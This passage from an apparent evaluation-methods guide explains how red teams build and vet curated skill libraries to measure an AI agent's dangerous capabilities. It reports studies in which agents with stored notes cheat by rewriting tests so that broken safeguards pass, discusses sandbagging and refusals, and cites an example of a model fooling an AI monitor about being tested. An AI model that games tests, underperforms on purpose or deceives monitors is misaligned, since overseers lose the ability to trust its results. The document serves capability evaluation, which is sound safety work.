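where the sum runs over the tasks t in C. Many lessons improved similar tasks but did damage on the look-alikes. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones. When the agent kept every lesson that had helped with its original task, errors built up in its memory. Some harmful lessons contained a sound rule, and the researchers could repair them by adding a condition for when the rule applied.

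In the till example, the agent might make one mistake and learn never to delete rows that share a receipt number. That rule would keep the refunds but also leave every true duplicate in the table. The better skill's narrower rule avoids both errors.

Tang and colleagues then built a test that a lesson must pass before the agent keeps it. The lesson has to raise the average score by at least 3 points on cases where it should help (8 by default), fail on no more than 5% of cases designed to expose overuse (16 by default), and lower the average score by no more than 1 point on cases the agent can already solve (16 by default). If a lesson helps but is too broad, the system can try once to narrow it.

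In one run, 104 of 380 candidate lessons passed. Another 101 would have helped with similar tasks, but the test rejected them. Those 101 failed on 22.8% of the overuse cases, compared with 1.3% for the lessons that passed. A team that checked only whether a lesson helped would therefore have accepted nearly as many bad lessons as good ones. The 1.3% means this run must have used non-default settings, because under the defaults a single failure in 16 is too many. When Tang and colleagues replaced the verifier with a language model's judgement, average completion on AppWorld fell from 78.8% to 74.1%, so a red team should use a real verifier wherever one exists.

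They also describe a subset of lessons chosen with hindsight, after seeing which ones had helped on similar tasks without harming others. They treat it as an oracle, a theoretical upper bound on careful selection, because an agent in use can't see those results in advance. Evaluators can see them, at least for their practice tasks, and this is one of their main advantages over an agent that learns alone. They should use this hindsight freely as long as they keep the final test tasks out of the selection.

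Such a subset is only the best selection from one pool of lessons, and another run might produce better ones. Judging lessons one at a time can also miss those that work together. In the earlier ten-step example, the agent succeeds 1% of the time without notes, about 9.5% with either note alone, and about 90% with both. If the team tested one of those notes by itself on eight cases, it would have a 45% chance of seeing no successes and might discard the note. Removing the note from the full set would show its value, because success would drop from 90% to 9.5%.

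The harms that matter for a curated state also differ from those that matter for an ordinary memory. Tang and colleagues want to protect everything the agent can already do. A red team cares only about the dangerous tasks, so it can keep a lesson that makes the agent better at breaking into servers even if that lesson ruins its customer service. The test cases for overuse and lost ability should therefore come from the dangerous tasks.

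### Step 4: test, read the transcripts and revise

After each draft, the agent attempts the practice tasks and the red team reads the transcripts. Li and colleagues worked out why some skills did harm by comparing transcripts with and without a skill, and the red team can do the same. It should check that the agent opened the skill, then find where the two attempts first diverge.

In the till example, the accountant reads the transcripts for the better skill and finds a mistake that would probably have been missed otherwise: the agent often counts the last line of a file, which is the total, as a sale. The accountant adds a one-sentence lesson about this, and the score rises from 47% to 62%.

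Small improvements are hard to detect. With 100 attempts for each version and a success rate near 60%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 14 points. To reduce it to 5 points, the team would need about 740 attempts per version. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces the margin somewhat. The team should make changes large enough to measure, and it shouldn't discard a sensible revision just because the score fell by three points.

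Repeated testing also overfits the notes to the practice tasks. Asgari and colleagues guarded against a similar problem when they used the ten expert grades to adjust an automatic grader. They used six grades to propose a change and the other four to decide whether to accept it. They accepted a change in only one of the five settings. A red team can likewise set aside some of its practice tasks and accept a major revision only if it improves performance on those too.

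The team also needs a stopping rule. Agents' own skills were still improving after several rounds in the experiments described earlier, so one round without progress is weak evidence that the library has reached its limit. A more reasonable rule would be to stop after three rounds without a measurable gain, including one by a new author.

### Step 5: build rival libraries and keep the best for each task

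A single team can get stuck on its first idea. Two or three groups should therefore work separately and compare their libraries only at the end. On SkillsBench, the human-written skills and SkillEvolver's each won on more than 20 tasks, which suggests that libraries from different authors make different mistakes. In the invented example, the three authors get these results on the practice tasks:

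| Main difficulty in the files | Tasks | No notes | Accountant | Engineer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 8 | 5% | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| Dates in different formats | 8 | 10% | 65% | 80% | 70% |
| Rows that break off halfway | 4 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| All tasks | 20 | 10% | 62% | 64% | 65% |

The three libraries have almost the same average, but using the best one for each file type gives 79%. Only the agent noticed that when a row breaks off, the till continues it on the next line. The accountant and the engineer concentrated on dates and duplicates because those caused most of the failures.

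The team should copy that discovery into the other two libraries and test each new version against the old one, since a merged library can score lower than its parts.

Comparing rival libraries also gives a rough estimate of how many useful tricks they have all missed. Suppose one group finds 12 tricks and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The first group found 6 of the second group's 10, so if all tricks are equally easy to find, it found about 60% of all useful tricks, and the total is about 20. Together the groups found 16, so they missed about 4. They probably missed more, because a trick that is hard for one group to find is usually hard for the other.

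### Step 6: freeze, version and record

The team freezes the libraries before anyone opens the final test tasks. They give each library a version number and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. The harness should restore the frozen copy before every attempt so the agent can't carry its edits into the next one.

Unless the memory is frozen during testing, the score would belong to a memory that kept changing, and it might also be too low. In one experiment by Asgari and colleagues, an agent that kept updating its warm playbook without grades scored 3.2 points lower on tau2-bench than it did with the same playbook frozen. They used their own version of ACE, which tended to lose useful content when it rewrote its memory, so the drop may be smaller in other systems.

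The agent attempts each of the 20 unseen till tasks ten times with each frozen library. The first five attempts determine which library is best for the task, and the other five give the score. The agent scores 71%, compared with 11% from a fresh start. This is lower than the 79% on the practice tasks, as one would expect after so much revision on them.

The record should include the hours each author worked, the tokens the model used for writing and testing, the number of attempts, and the score after every revision. Without these, nobody can compare the team's effort with the accumulation budget, B. It should also list failed ideas, so that colleagues don't repeat them and a reviewer can see what the team tried.

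The team should also record how many tokens the agent uses in the test, because skills can change this a lot. Among the attempts that Li and colleagues measured, Claude Opus 4.7's token use per attempt with skills rose from about 4.3 million to 6.4 million in Claude Code but fell from 1.8 million to 1.1 million in OpenHands. If the test has a fixed token limit, a good skill could fail only because the agent runs out of tokens while following it.

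### Handling a dangerous library

Unlike a skill for till records, a good skill for breaking into a hospital's network would help someone commit a crime. It may be more dangerous than an ordinary document, because its writers have tested and revised it until a model could follow it. Skills are just files, and Li and colleagues list easy sharing and use across different harnesses among their defining features. A thief could therefore give the library to another model, perhaps one with no safeguards. A weaker model can gain a lot this way, as in the earlier result where Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better with skills from a stronger model.

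The safest library leaves out the dangerous procedure, so where possible the team should write skills for harmless proxy tasks, such as attacking a purpose-built network that runs invented software. The files are then less useful to a thief, but the result depends more on how well the proxy represents the real task.

If the team has to write the real procedure, only a few named, vetted people should do it. Each author can work on one part, with one or two people who see the whole. This limits what any one person could leak but makes it harder to notice how the parts fit together, so those one or two people need enough time to test the complete library. When the model helps with the writing, its prompts and drafts may stay in the logs of the company that runs it, so the team should arrange how long those logs are kept before the work begins.

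The files belong in encrypted storage that logs who opens them, outside any folder that agents in ordinary use can read. Transcripts need the same protection, because an agent that opens a skill copies its text into the transcript. The developer must also keep both out of its training data, or the next model may learn the contents.

The test is risky because it gives a capable agent the best attack manual the team could write. After the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an evaluator shouldn't rely on a single barrier. The test machines should have no route to the internet or to other agents, and the team should wipe them after each attempt.

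The team can publish a good deal without releasing the library:

- the scores for each kind of harm, with and without the notes
- the accumulation budget that the scores are meant to cover
- the authors' qualifications, hours and tokens
- the number and length of the skills, and the score after each revision
- the hash of the frozen files
- a complete library for a harmless task, so that outsiders can judge the quality of the work

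The method can be public even if the material isn't. UK AISI, for example, publishes its elicitation checklist. The skills, lessons and transcripts should stay private. The detailed results of step 1 should too, because an attacker could use a list of the exact steps at which an agent fails to work out what to fix. An auditor with the right clearance can read the files on the team's premises and use the hash to confirm that they are the ones the team tested.

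The developer will need the library again when it changes the model or the harness, so it has to keep a copy after the test. It can limit itself to one copy, make one person responsible for it, and destroy it when the safety claim that depends on it lapses.

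## Keeping the curated state from overshooting

Suppose evaluators would call an agent dangerous at a success rate of 20%. They install the best notes they can write, including some the agent could never have written. If it scores 6%, the extra help strengthens the inability argument, because the agent failed with more than it could have gathered alone. If it scores 55%, the evaluators can't tell whether the agent could have reached 20% by itself or needed the extra help.

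If the curated state overshoots what the agent could learn by itself, the agent may succeed only because of the extra help, and a safe system may be judged unsafe. An unsafe system may pass if the curated state undershoots and the agent fails. Passing an unsafe system is usually the worse error, so a red team should help the agent generously and check most carefully for overshoot after it succeeds.

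However, a failure is strong evidence only if the help given to the agent could have worked. Notes full of answers to old practice tasks can crowd out general skills, and an agent that fails with them might have passed with better notes. The team should therefore check the notes for leaked answers before every test.

A developer whose agent scores 55% against a threshold of 20% has a strong motive to delete "unfair" notes until the score drops. The team should write down its rules for excluding notes before anyone sees the score, and always publish the original score too.

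### Four sources of overshoot

A curated score can be too high for four reasons. The examples in this table use the earlier task, in which an agent merges error-filled till records from a chain of shops.

| Source | Example | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the test tasks | A note gives the number of duplicate rows in the file from branch 12 | New versions of the tasks with different data |
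| Knowledge the agent couldn't have found within its accumulation budget, B | An engineer remembers an undocumented fault in one model of till | Remove the note and run the test again |
| Human labour packed into scripts | A 600-line program merges the files by itself | Give the same scripts to a much weaker model |
| Cheating | The agent finds the verifier's correct copy and submits it | Score the work again in a clean environment, and add tasks with no honest solution |

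### Keeping answers out of the notes

SkillsBench has the most detailed published rules against leaked answers. An automated check by Li and colleagues rejects a submission if its skills contain any of the following:

- filenames, paths or identifiers from the task
- "magic numbers", meaning constants that matter only for this task
- the exact commands that solve it
- expected outputs, or references to particular tests

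A model-based checker screens every submission for these leaks before a person reviews it. Contributors must also draw their skills from public sources or earlier professional experience, independently of the task's specification. The task instructions never name a skill, so the agent must work out which one applies.

An agent-written skill from the same benchmark shows what happens without such rules. The task was to repair a web app, and the agent wrote its skill inside the environment that the verifier would later grade. The skill named the components at fault, listed every identifier the verifier would check and gave the order for the repairs. The agent passed every time with this skill and never with the human-written one, which had only general guidance and measurement tools. Li and colleagues class this as leakage, although it was the clearest win for self-generated skills in their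 audit.

These checks work best on literal matches. A note such as "the error is usually in the second-largest branch" contains no filename or constant, but it could still give the answer away. Keeping the skills independent of the task is also hard, because the same contributor submits both. A red team can do better by having one group write the notes and another write the final test tasks.

SkillEvolver's auditor, a fresh session that can't see the writer's reasoning, makes a similar check. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues give it the scored practice attempts but no data from the final test, and it works through a fixed list. Some of the items concern skills that agents ignore, while these concern skills that fit the practice task too closely:

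- The name or description borrows a noun from the practice task, where it should describe the general operation.
- Any string of four or more characters matches a filename, field or value in the practice data.
- A script expects a particular column or sheet without first checking what the file contains.
- An instruction such as "never do this" has no support in the recorded attempts and isn't common knowledge.
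- A rule includes a threshold or code that the agent should work out afresh for each task.

The audit can fail. In a planning task for a simulated household, agents ignored a correct skill because its description didn't prompt them to open it. The revised description named the SkillsBench task and mentioned a known error, and the agent went from no passes to five out of five. An agent in real use would never see that task name, so part of the gain may have come from recognising the benchmark.

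Testing on new versions of the tasks catches leaks that a reader misses. For example, a skill that depends on a filename from SkillEvolver's practice tasks fails in the final test because the file isn't there. A red team can run the same kind of test after building its library. If the library scores 70% on the original tasks and 40% on new versions, while an agent without notes scores 10% on both, leaks could account for up to 30 points. The red team needs the agent without notes to check that the new versions aren't simply harder.

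What counts as a leak depends on the deployment. An agent that works on one company's network for six months can learn that network's filenames and write them down. If the test is meant to represent such a deployment, the curated state can include notes about the network that the agent could have gathered there within B. Notes copied from the verifier or the reference solution are leaks in any deployment.

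### Knowledge the agent could not have found

The red team should label every item in the library with how the agent could have learned it, in enough detail for an outsider to dispute the label.

| Label | Example from the till records | Within B? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | The names of the columns in each file | Yes |
| Trial and error | A refund repeats the original receipt number | Yes, if the agent learns that its attempt failed |
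| Public source | A rule in the till maker's online manual | Only with internet access |
| Private expertise | An undocumented fault that an engineer remembers | Probably not |
| Test material | The correct number of rows for branch 12 | No, so delete it |

SkillEvolver's auditor would reject an unsupported instruction. A red team shouldn't, because its job is to anticipate discoveries that don't yet appear in any recorded attempt. It can keep the instruction, label it as unsupported and measure how much the scores depend on it. Someone who hasn't seen the scores should assign the labels, or at least check them.

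Removing one item at a time helped the team prune the library, and it now shows which items the agent's success depends on. If the score stays above the danger threshold without a doubtful item, the team doesn't have to settle whether the agent could have learned that item by itself. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) mentions ASSAY, a method for estimating the contributions of skills. A team with a large library could use it to decide what to remove first.

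This can miss overshoot when two items contain the same secret, so the team should also remove all items with the same label at once. If the till library scores 71% in full and 68% without any private expertise, that expertise contributes little to the score. If the score drops to 15% without it, most of the result depends on private expertise.

The team also needs to know whether the content of the notes matters. Adding even useless text might change how an agent works, for example by making it more careful, so the usual control is irrelevant text of the same length and format. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), agents passed 68.3% of data-science tasks without skills, 67.5% with model-written skills and 66.9% with equally long guidance about office supplies. The 0.6-point difference between the skills and the office-supply guidance has a 95% confidence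 interval from −2.2 to +3.4, so there is no sign that the content helped.

*SkillCenter* (2026) used three irrelevant skills as a placebo. Skills that the agent found by keyword search never did better than the placebo. The right skill, given directly, was decisive only where the agent lacked the knowledge. One set of tasks depended on conventions that appeared only in the skill. No amount of practice would reveal those conventions, so for a red team these tasks are a pure case of knowledge the agent can't learn by itself.

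Suppose a curated library raises an agent's score from 10% to 40%, and irrelevant text of the same length raises it to 35%. Only 5 of the 30 points come from what the red team wrote. The agent gained the other 25 without new knowledge, so they aren't overshoot. The original 10% was too low, and the evaluators should look for what lowered the agent's score in the fresh-start test.

### Scripts that do the work themselves

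A script can do most of a task for the agent. If a person spends two weeks writing one that merges any set of till records, an agent that only has to run it will score well, and the test will mostly measure the person's programming.

SkillEvolver's audit flags a script of more than 200 lines as an important issue and one of more than 400 as a critical issue, because scripts that long are almost always complete solutions. It also looks for scripts that choose between several ready-made answers based on keywords in the task.

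A more direct test is to give the library to a much weaker model. If that model does nearly as well as the agent when both have the library, most of the agent's performance probably comes from the library. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind on 30 AppWorld tasks, in which GPT-5.5 wrote skills for Qwen3-Coder-Next to use. Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% of attempts without skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with harmful ones meant for the same purposes. The useful skills therefore added 17 percentage points for a model that didn't write them, but the results don't separate scripts from instructions or include a margin of error.

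A red team should separate what the curated notes and scripts contribute from what the agent itself contributes. In a hypothetical example, a weak model scores 2% on the till records without notes, 6% with the written instructions, and 61% with the scripts as well. The agent under test scores 71% with everything, so most of its score comes from the scripts. The weak model must be able to open files and run programs, because otherwise it would fail however much of the task the scripts solve.

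Even that result wouldn't prove overshoot, because the agent might have written the scripts itself, as GPT-4o did for the Game of 24. To check, the team can delete a script, keep the description of what it does, and give the agent a practice session with the feedback that B allows. If the agent writes a program that works about as well, the original can stay. A failure is more informative than a success because the description is a hint, and an agent that can't write the program with that hint probably wouldn't have invented it without one.

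### Scores gained by cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. It might edit the tests, copy a hidden answer or exploit a fault in the verifier. Notes can make this more likely, even if nobody intended them to.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The agents were first given legitimate maintenance work in which a small program was correct and locked against changes, but its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The agents kept their own notes over ten such sessions and often wrote down a rule to update the test when it disagrees with a locked program.

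The agents then took those notes to ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so every pass is a form of cheating. The prompt also included the benchmark's usual warning against it. The results on 348 tasks were:

| Model | Increase in cheating with notes, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 |
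| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 |

Without notes, the first four models cheated at similar rates, between 28% and 30%. With notes, Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29% to 74%. Among the Sonnet and Opus models, the stronger ones were more affected. But the rate for Fable 5, the strongest of the five, rose only from 18% to 19%, so the pattern doesn't hold for all strong models. An evaluator has to measure the effect for the model under test.

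The cheating can be hard to spot. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues gave agents correct tests that exposed broken safeguards, such as a permission check that let unknown users delete things. Agents with notes often changed the tests to make them pass. In 79% of those cases they rewrote the expected answer to match the faulty output, and in another 20% they changed the input to avoid the fault. None of the Claude models hid a fault by deleting a test, so an evaluator who only counted the tests would have missed their changes.

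A red team's advice could have the same effect. "Keep working until every check passes" is sensible advice for merging till records, but an agent may take it as permission to alter the check. Reading the library won't reliably reveal this problem. In Liang and colleagues' experiments on agents that skipped safety checks, how broadly a note was worded didn't consistently predict how often the agent behaved unsafely.

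The team can copy only the finished work into a clean environment and score it there with the original verifier, as Liang and colleagues did with their altered tests. It can also keep the answers and the verifier's files off the machine while the agent works, as *SkillCenter* did. Finally, it can mix in impossible tasks and compare how often the agent "passes" them with and without the notes. If the rate rises from, say, 5% to 40% with the notes, the team should read the transcripts of successes on the ordinary tasks before counting them.

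The team should record cheating separately, because it can be relevant to another score. An agent that breaks into the folder containing the answers has shown some ability to break into folders, even though it hasn't shown that it can merge till records. If breaking into folders is one of the harms on the red team's list, the team should count the break-in toward the score for that harm.

### Pricing the help

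Two items with the same source label, such as "private expertise", can give away very different amounts of the solution. The team can measure how much help the agent needs by giving it a series of hints, from the general method to the exact step, and finding the least specific hint that lets it succeed.

Teachers have a similar problem. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a programming tutor with eight levels of help. The lowest is encouragement, followed by restating the problem, pointing to a relevant concept and asking a leading question about the next step. At higher levels, the tutor can describe the approach in words, work through a different problem, outline the code with the key lines missing and show the full solution. The levels are explicit, so another program can check whether the tutor has gone beyond the permitted one.

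*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) studies discovery with a shorter ladder of three hint levels. The researchers train a model to forget a well-known algorithm, then ask it to solve a programming problem that requires an equally fast algorithm. The model can experiment with a Python interpreter and gets either no hint, a general hint about the approach, or a detailed explanation in words. This design is close to what a red team needs because it tests whether a model can recover an idea it no longer has.

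The rungs must differ in what they reveal as well as in how they are worded. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) varied only the wording, rewriting 88 skill documents in four styles, from broad principles to detailed checklists. It used a list of each document's content to check that every version kept the essentials and added nothing unsupported. A red team can use the same kind of list to record which facts each rung adds.

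Take a practice network that runs invented software. The red team's notes include one sentence explaining that the backup program will run any file in a certain folder. The team replaces that sentence with weaker hints and gets these invented results:

| Help, in addition to the other notes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No hint | 3% |
| Look at programs that run with administrator rights | 9% |
| Look at how the backup program chooses what to run | 41% |
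| The full sentence | 55% |

The agent doesn't need the full sentence. Once it knows which program to examine, it can usually work out the rest.

Help can also be measured in bits. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and a choice among N options supplies at most log₂ N bits. If 16 programs on the network run with administrator rights, a hint that identifies the backup program supplies at most 4 bits, and an agent with enough time could check all 16. A hint that gives a random password of eight lower-case letters could also fit in one short line, but it supplies about 38 bits, because there are roughly 209 billion possible passwords.

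An expert can supply bits of information without writing anything. Suppose the agent proposes eight actions at each of five steps, and the expert picks the best one each time. Each choice supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the five choices supply at most 15 bits, enough to pick out one of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences.

This gives a minimum for how often the agent would succeed alone. If the five choices were random, the agent would in effect be acting without the expert, and all five would match the expert's with probability 1 in 32,768. So if the agent succeeds 60% of the time with the expert, it must succeed alone at least 0.6/32,768 of the time, or about once in 55,000 attempts. The true rate could be far higher, because other sequences of choices may also work.

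How many tries 15 bits can save depends on the feedback in B. Suppose that only one of eight actions is right at each of five steps, and that the agent can return to a step and try the same options again. If it learns immediately whether each action worked, it needs at most 8 × 5 = 40 tries. If it learns only at the end whether the whole sequence worked, it may need to try all 32,768 sequences.

A few bits can have a large effect on the score. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which proves the log₂ N limit for choosing among training runs, points out that one bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one. The bit count also excludes the work of thinking up the options. The 4-bit estimate for the backup program assumes that the agent already has a list of 16 programs and knows that the list matters. An insight that takes few words and few bits may still be very hard to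 reach, so the team should also use the ladder.

### When one human insight decides the result

The sentence about the backup folder raises the agent's score from 3% to 55%, past a danger threshold of 20%. It isn't a leaked answer or a large script, and the agent didn't cheat. An engineer found it after 60 hours using only the practice network and tools that the agent also has, but nobody knows whether the agent would have found it in six months.

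The main argument for leaving the insight in is that the ceiling has to cover rare discoveries. One engineer needed 60 hours, while an agent may have thousands, and if many copies share a store, only one copy has to find the folder. Given a hint that names the right program, the agent can also do most of the work itself. Calling the insight "too clever" for the agent would assume the inability that the test is supposed to establish. And if outsiders can install skills, it hardly matters whether the agent could have found this one alone.

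However, a claim about what the agent could learn alone has to exclude some human insights. If they all count, a brilliant enough red team could make almost any agent look dangerous, and the score would measure the team as much as the agent. Developers would also have a reason to hire less inventive people. The engineer may have relied on years of experience with similar software, which the 60 hours don't include. The agent's 3% without the sentence is also evidence about what it could learn alone, especially if it had plenty of attempts and good feedback.

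For the safety decision, I would keep the insight in unless direct evidence shows that the agent could not have reached it by itself, because wrongly keeping it is less dangerous than wrongly removing it. That evidence would have to come from free runs. The ladder alone can only make one answer more plausible. If the agent had failed at every rung below the full sentence, the case for removing the insight would be stronger.

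The report on the test should give both scores together, as in "55% with all notes and 3% without the sentence about the backup folder, against a threshold of 20%." It should also include who found the insight, how long that took, what they had access to and how the agent did on each rung of the ladder. If several insights are in dispute, readers need the score with all of them, with none of them and with each one removed in turn.

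The developer can also change the deployment so that the disputed insight no longer helps, or have the operator wipe the memory more often, and then repeat the test. While the agent is in use, the operator can search its notes for any mention of the backup folder. If the insight appears there, the agent has found it, and the 3% no longer supports the inability argument.

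## Keeping the curated state from undershooting

A score of 6% against a danger threshold of 20% is reassuring only if the agent couldn't have done much better with notes it wrote itself. A developer has much more reason to question a high score, which may delay a release, than a low one. Mistakes that lower the score are therefore more likely to go unnoticed, so the team has to look for them.

### Skills the agent doesn't open or follow

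An agent can't benefit from a skill it never reads. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured how much this matters on 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three runs per task in each condition. They made the human-written skills harder to find in stages. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

| Skills available | Pass rate | Runs that opened every human-written skill |
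|---|---|---|
| Human-written, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | not given |
| Human-written, and the agent chooses | 51.2% | 49% |
| Human-written plus distractors, five skills in total | 43.5% | 31% |
| None | 35.4% | none to open |

When the agent chose which skills to load, it kept about four-fifths of the gain it got from forced loading. With distractors in the library, it kept only two-fifths, although every useful skill was still there.

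Li and colleagues concluded instead that finding the skills is usually not the bottleneck on SkillsBench. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups count. Li and colleagues count a run if the agent opens any of the task's skills, while the 49% from Liu and colleagues includes only runs that opened all of them. The difference matters because about three-quarters of the tasks come with several skills. By the looser count, Claude's rate in the experiment by Liu and colleagues was 62%.

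That still leaves 38% of runs in which the agent opened nothing, which counting doesn't explain. Differences between models and harnesses probably account for some of them. Kimi K2.5, which ran in a different harness, opened at least one skill in 86% of runs. But it passed 38.9% of the time when it chose which skills to load and 38.5% when it had to load them all, so opening more skills isn't enough to raise the score.

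A low loading rate can hide a dangerous ability. Suppose reading a skill raises the agent's success rate from 5% to 60%, but the agent reads it in only a quarter of its attempts. The overall score is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 19%, just under the threshold of 20%.

The team should therefore test both forced and natural loading. The forced score belongs in the ceiling because an agent that keeps its own notes could fix the loading problem itself, by rewriting a vague description or keeping its lessons in a playbook that the harness always shows it. Natural loading is still worth testing because reading everything uses up context and can lower the score. For each task, the team can use whichever loading method scores higher, again choosing it on one set of attempts and measuring it on another. It should also install rival libraries one at a time, since each would distract the agent from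 the others.

An agent may also read a skill and then do what it would have done anyway. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, found an easy way to check for this. They had a model write ten skills on the same topic as an expert's skill, without showing it the expert's version. They then marked every instruction in the expert's skill that none of the ten contained, and added a note asking the agent to include the marked parts in its plan as written.

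The expert's wording stayed the same, yet all six models improved on SkillsBench, with gains of 1.1 to 12.6 points and an average of 4.8. On 87 tasks, that range is equivalent to one to eleven more passes, so the smallest gain could be luck. A red team can mark its own library the same way and test it again. If the score rises, the unmarked library was undershooting.

### Skills that replace a better method

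The 13 SkillsBench tasks on which agents did worse with human-written skills show how good advice can do harm. In paired transcripts, Li and colleagues found that the skill for a cruise-control task led agents to try a more principled optimisation instead of a simpler route to a valid answer. On tasks about scheduling exams and translating code from Python to Scala, agents followed a general recipe in place of direct coding and debugging, which worked better. On two other tasks, agents got stuck with tools they couldn't debug. One involved Suricata, a program that watches network traffic for attacks, and the other involved repairing a vulnerability in remote-login software.

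The drops were small. Each task's pass rate covers 54 attempts, three for each of the 18 combinations of model and harness, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four fewer passes. Several other drops amount to one to three fewer passes, which could be chance. The paired transcripts are therefore better evidence of harm than the scores. But the drop for a single combination could be much larger than the average, and the red team is testing only one combination.

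Using the fresh-start score wherever it is higher, as recommended earlier, reduces the undershoot but can still leave the estimate too low. The agent might beat both scores if it had the skill's facts and could choose its own method. The team can test this by writing a second version of each skill that keeps the facts and leaves out the method. For the till records, "a refund repeats the receipt number with a negative amount" is a fact, while "load everything into a database" is a method. If the agent does better with the facts alone, the prescribed method was lowering its score.

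### Methods no person would demonstrate

Even a skill that helps may be far from the best one for this agent. In the Redwood Research post on bounding risk, Clymer argues that models might do much worse by imitating people than by using strategies suited to their own abilities. In one of his examples, a model recognises who is behind an anonymous Twitter account from the style and content of the posts, and uses this to convince an AI monitor that it isn't in a test. A person doing a safety test in a hurry probably wouldn't find such a fact, and so wouldn't think of the strategy.

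Clymer's argument is about training on human demonstrations, but it applies equally to written advice. Agents that could practise have already written skills that outperform human-written ones. People can compensate by spending a week working out an action that an agent produces in five minutes, but this helps only if they look for the right kind of solution.

To find methods that people would miss, the team can give the agent the goal, the facts and a verifier, but no procedure, and let it attempt the task many times in different ways. Someone then reads the successful transcripts for anything that isn't in the library. With the till records, an accountant would look at a few files and work out sensible rules. An agent might instead write 500 combinations of rules, run them all and keep the one whose totals match the last line of every file, a method that few accountants would recommend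 but that may score higher.

Clymer points out that this search has limits too, because there are sometimes too many strategies to explore even with reinforcement learning. One of his examples is steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text. A model may be good at only a few of the many ways to do it, and people might not guess which.

### Agents that refuse or hold back

An agent can also fail a dangerous task by refusing to do it. Experience may make refusal more likely, according to Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*. They gave seven open-weight models 400 harmful requests, such as committing fraud or getting into someone's account. Each request followed zero to twenty ordinary tasks in the same conversation, such as checking a balance or listing files. Another model judged whether the agent carried out the harmful action or meant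 to.

After twenty ordinary tasks, the share of requests handled safely was 9 to 52 percentage points higher than at the start for all seven models. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 5.7% at the start to 38.8% after one ordinary task and 57.8% after twenty. The effect depended mainly on the ordinary requests, and most models still became safer when the agent's replies to them were left empty. Agents that had actually carried out the earlier tasks kept their abilities on two benchmarks of ordinary tool use.

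That is good for safety in use but a problem for a capability test. An agent that becomes more cautious but no less able will score lower on dangerous tasks, and evaluators may mistake its caution for inability.

It isn't clear how far this applies to a curated state. The history in these experiments was earlier tasks in the same conversation, with no stored skills or notes, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters. Notes can also have the opposite effect. Liang and colleagues found that agents cheated more with their own notes installed. An evaluator therefore has to measure whether a warm start changes the agent's willingness.

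The simplest precaution is to start every attempt in a new conversation, with the dangerous task first. If the developer has a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to comply with any request, the team should use it. Redwood Research thinks such training can remove an aversion to harm fairly easily if it includes some dangerous tasks. The team can also write a second version of its notes in neutral language, because a skill that describes its purpose as an attack may provoke refusals that the agent's own notes wouldn't.

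The report on the test should list refusals separately. Suppose the agent refuses in 30 of 100 runs, succeeds in 14 and fails in 56. Its overall score is 14%, but it succeeded in 20% of the runs where it tried the task, which reaches the threshold. Even 20% may understate its ability, since it may have refused the tasks it was best at.

Sandbagging is harder to deal with because the agent needn't announce it and can ignore better notes. Clymer argues that sandbagging on only a few tasks can sometimes be detected because the model fails problems easier than ones it solves, while ordinary training is more likely to remove sandbagging that covers many tasks. Such inconsistent failures are a reason to stop relying on the notes and try fine-tuning.

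### The agent can go on learning from the notes

A red team that scores its notes on the day it finishes them treats them as final, but an agent in use would keep adding to them. An experiment by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, shows why this matters. They built a small controller that decides, at each step, whether an agent should look up a few notes or many, reuse a plan that worked before, tidy its memory or leave it alone. After each task, the controller rates choices that preceded a success higher and those that preceded a failure lower.

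They tried different starting estimates on ALFWorld, the 134 household tasks on which Shinn and colleagues had tested written reflection. The warm start used sensible guesses, for example that looking things up usually helps. The cold start set every estimate to zero, and the misleading start reversed the warm start's guesses.

| Starting estimates | First 30 tasks | Remaining 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|
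| Sensible (warm start) | 46.7% | 74.0% |
| Zero (cold start) | 33.3% | 73.1% |
| Misleading | 26.7% | 71.2% |
| No learning controller, fixed rules | 43.3% | 64.4% |

The warm start brought four more successes in the first 30 tasks and only one more in the remaining 104. An evaluator who stopped after 30 tasks would have recorded a 46.7% success rate for an agent that later reached 74.0%. Even the agent with misleading estimates would have passed that supposed ceiling.

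These results are limited evidence about a red team's written notes, because Jiang and colleagues instead seeded the policy for managing the memory. The agent was also storing its experience throughout, which probably explains much of the rise, since the version with fixed rules also improved by 21 points. The comparison has no error bars, and a difference of four tasks in 30 could be luck. A head start may last longer when it consists of facts the agent would rarely discover.

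Jiang and colleagues found that a controller with a frozen inherited state scored lower than one that learned from scratch. They moved a controller trained on ALFWorld to simulated science experiments, where it scored 35.0% with its estimates frozen and 39.0% when it kept adjusting them. A new controller that learned from scratch scored 38.0%. The order was the same on two other benchmarks, though the gaps were smaller.

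A red team should let the agent practise with the curated state installed, save copies of the memory along the way, score each copy, and use the highest score. This matches how S, the score of a free run, is defined, as the highest success rate at any point. The team freezes each copy before scoring it, so the memory still stays fixed during the final test.

### Rewriting without feedback wears notes away

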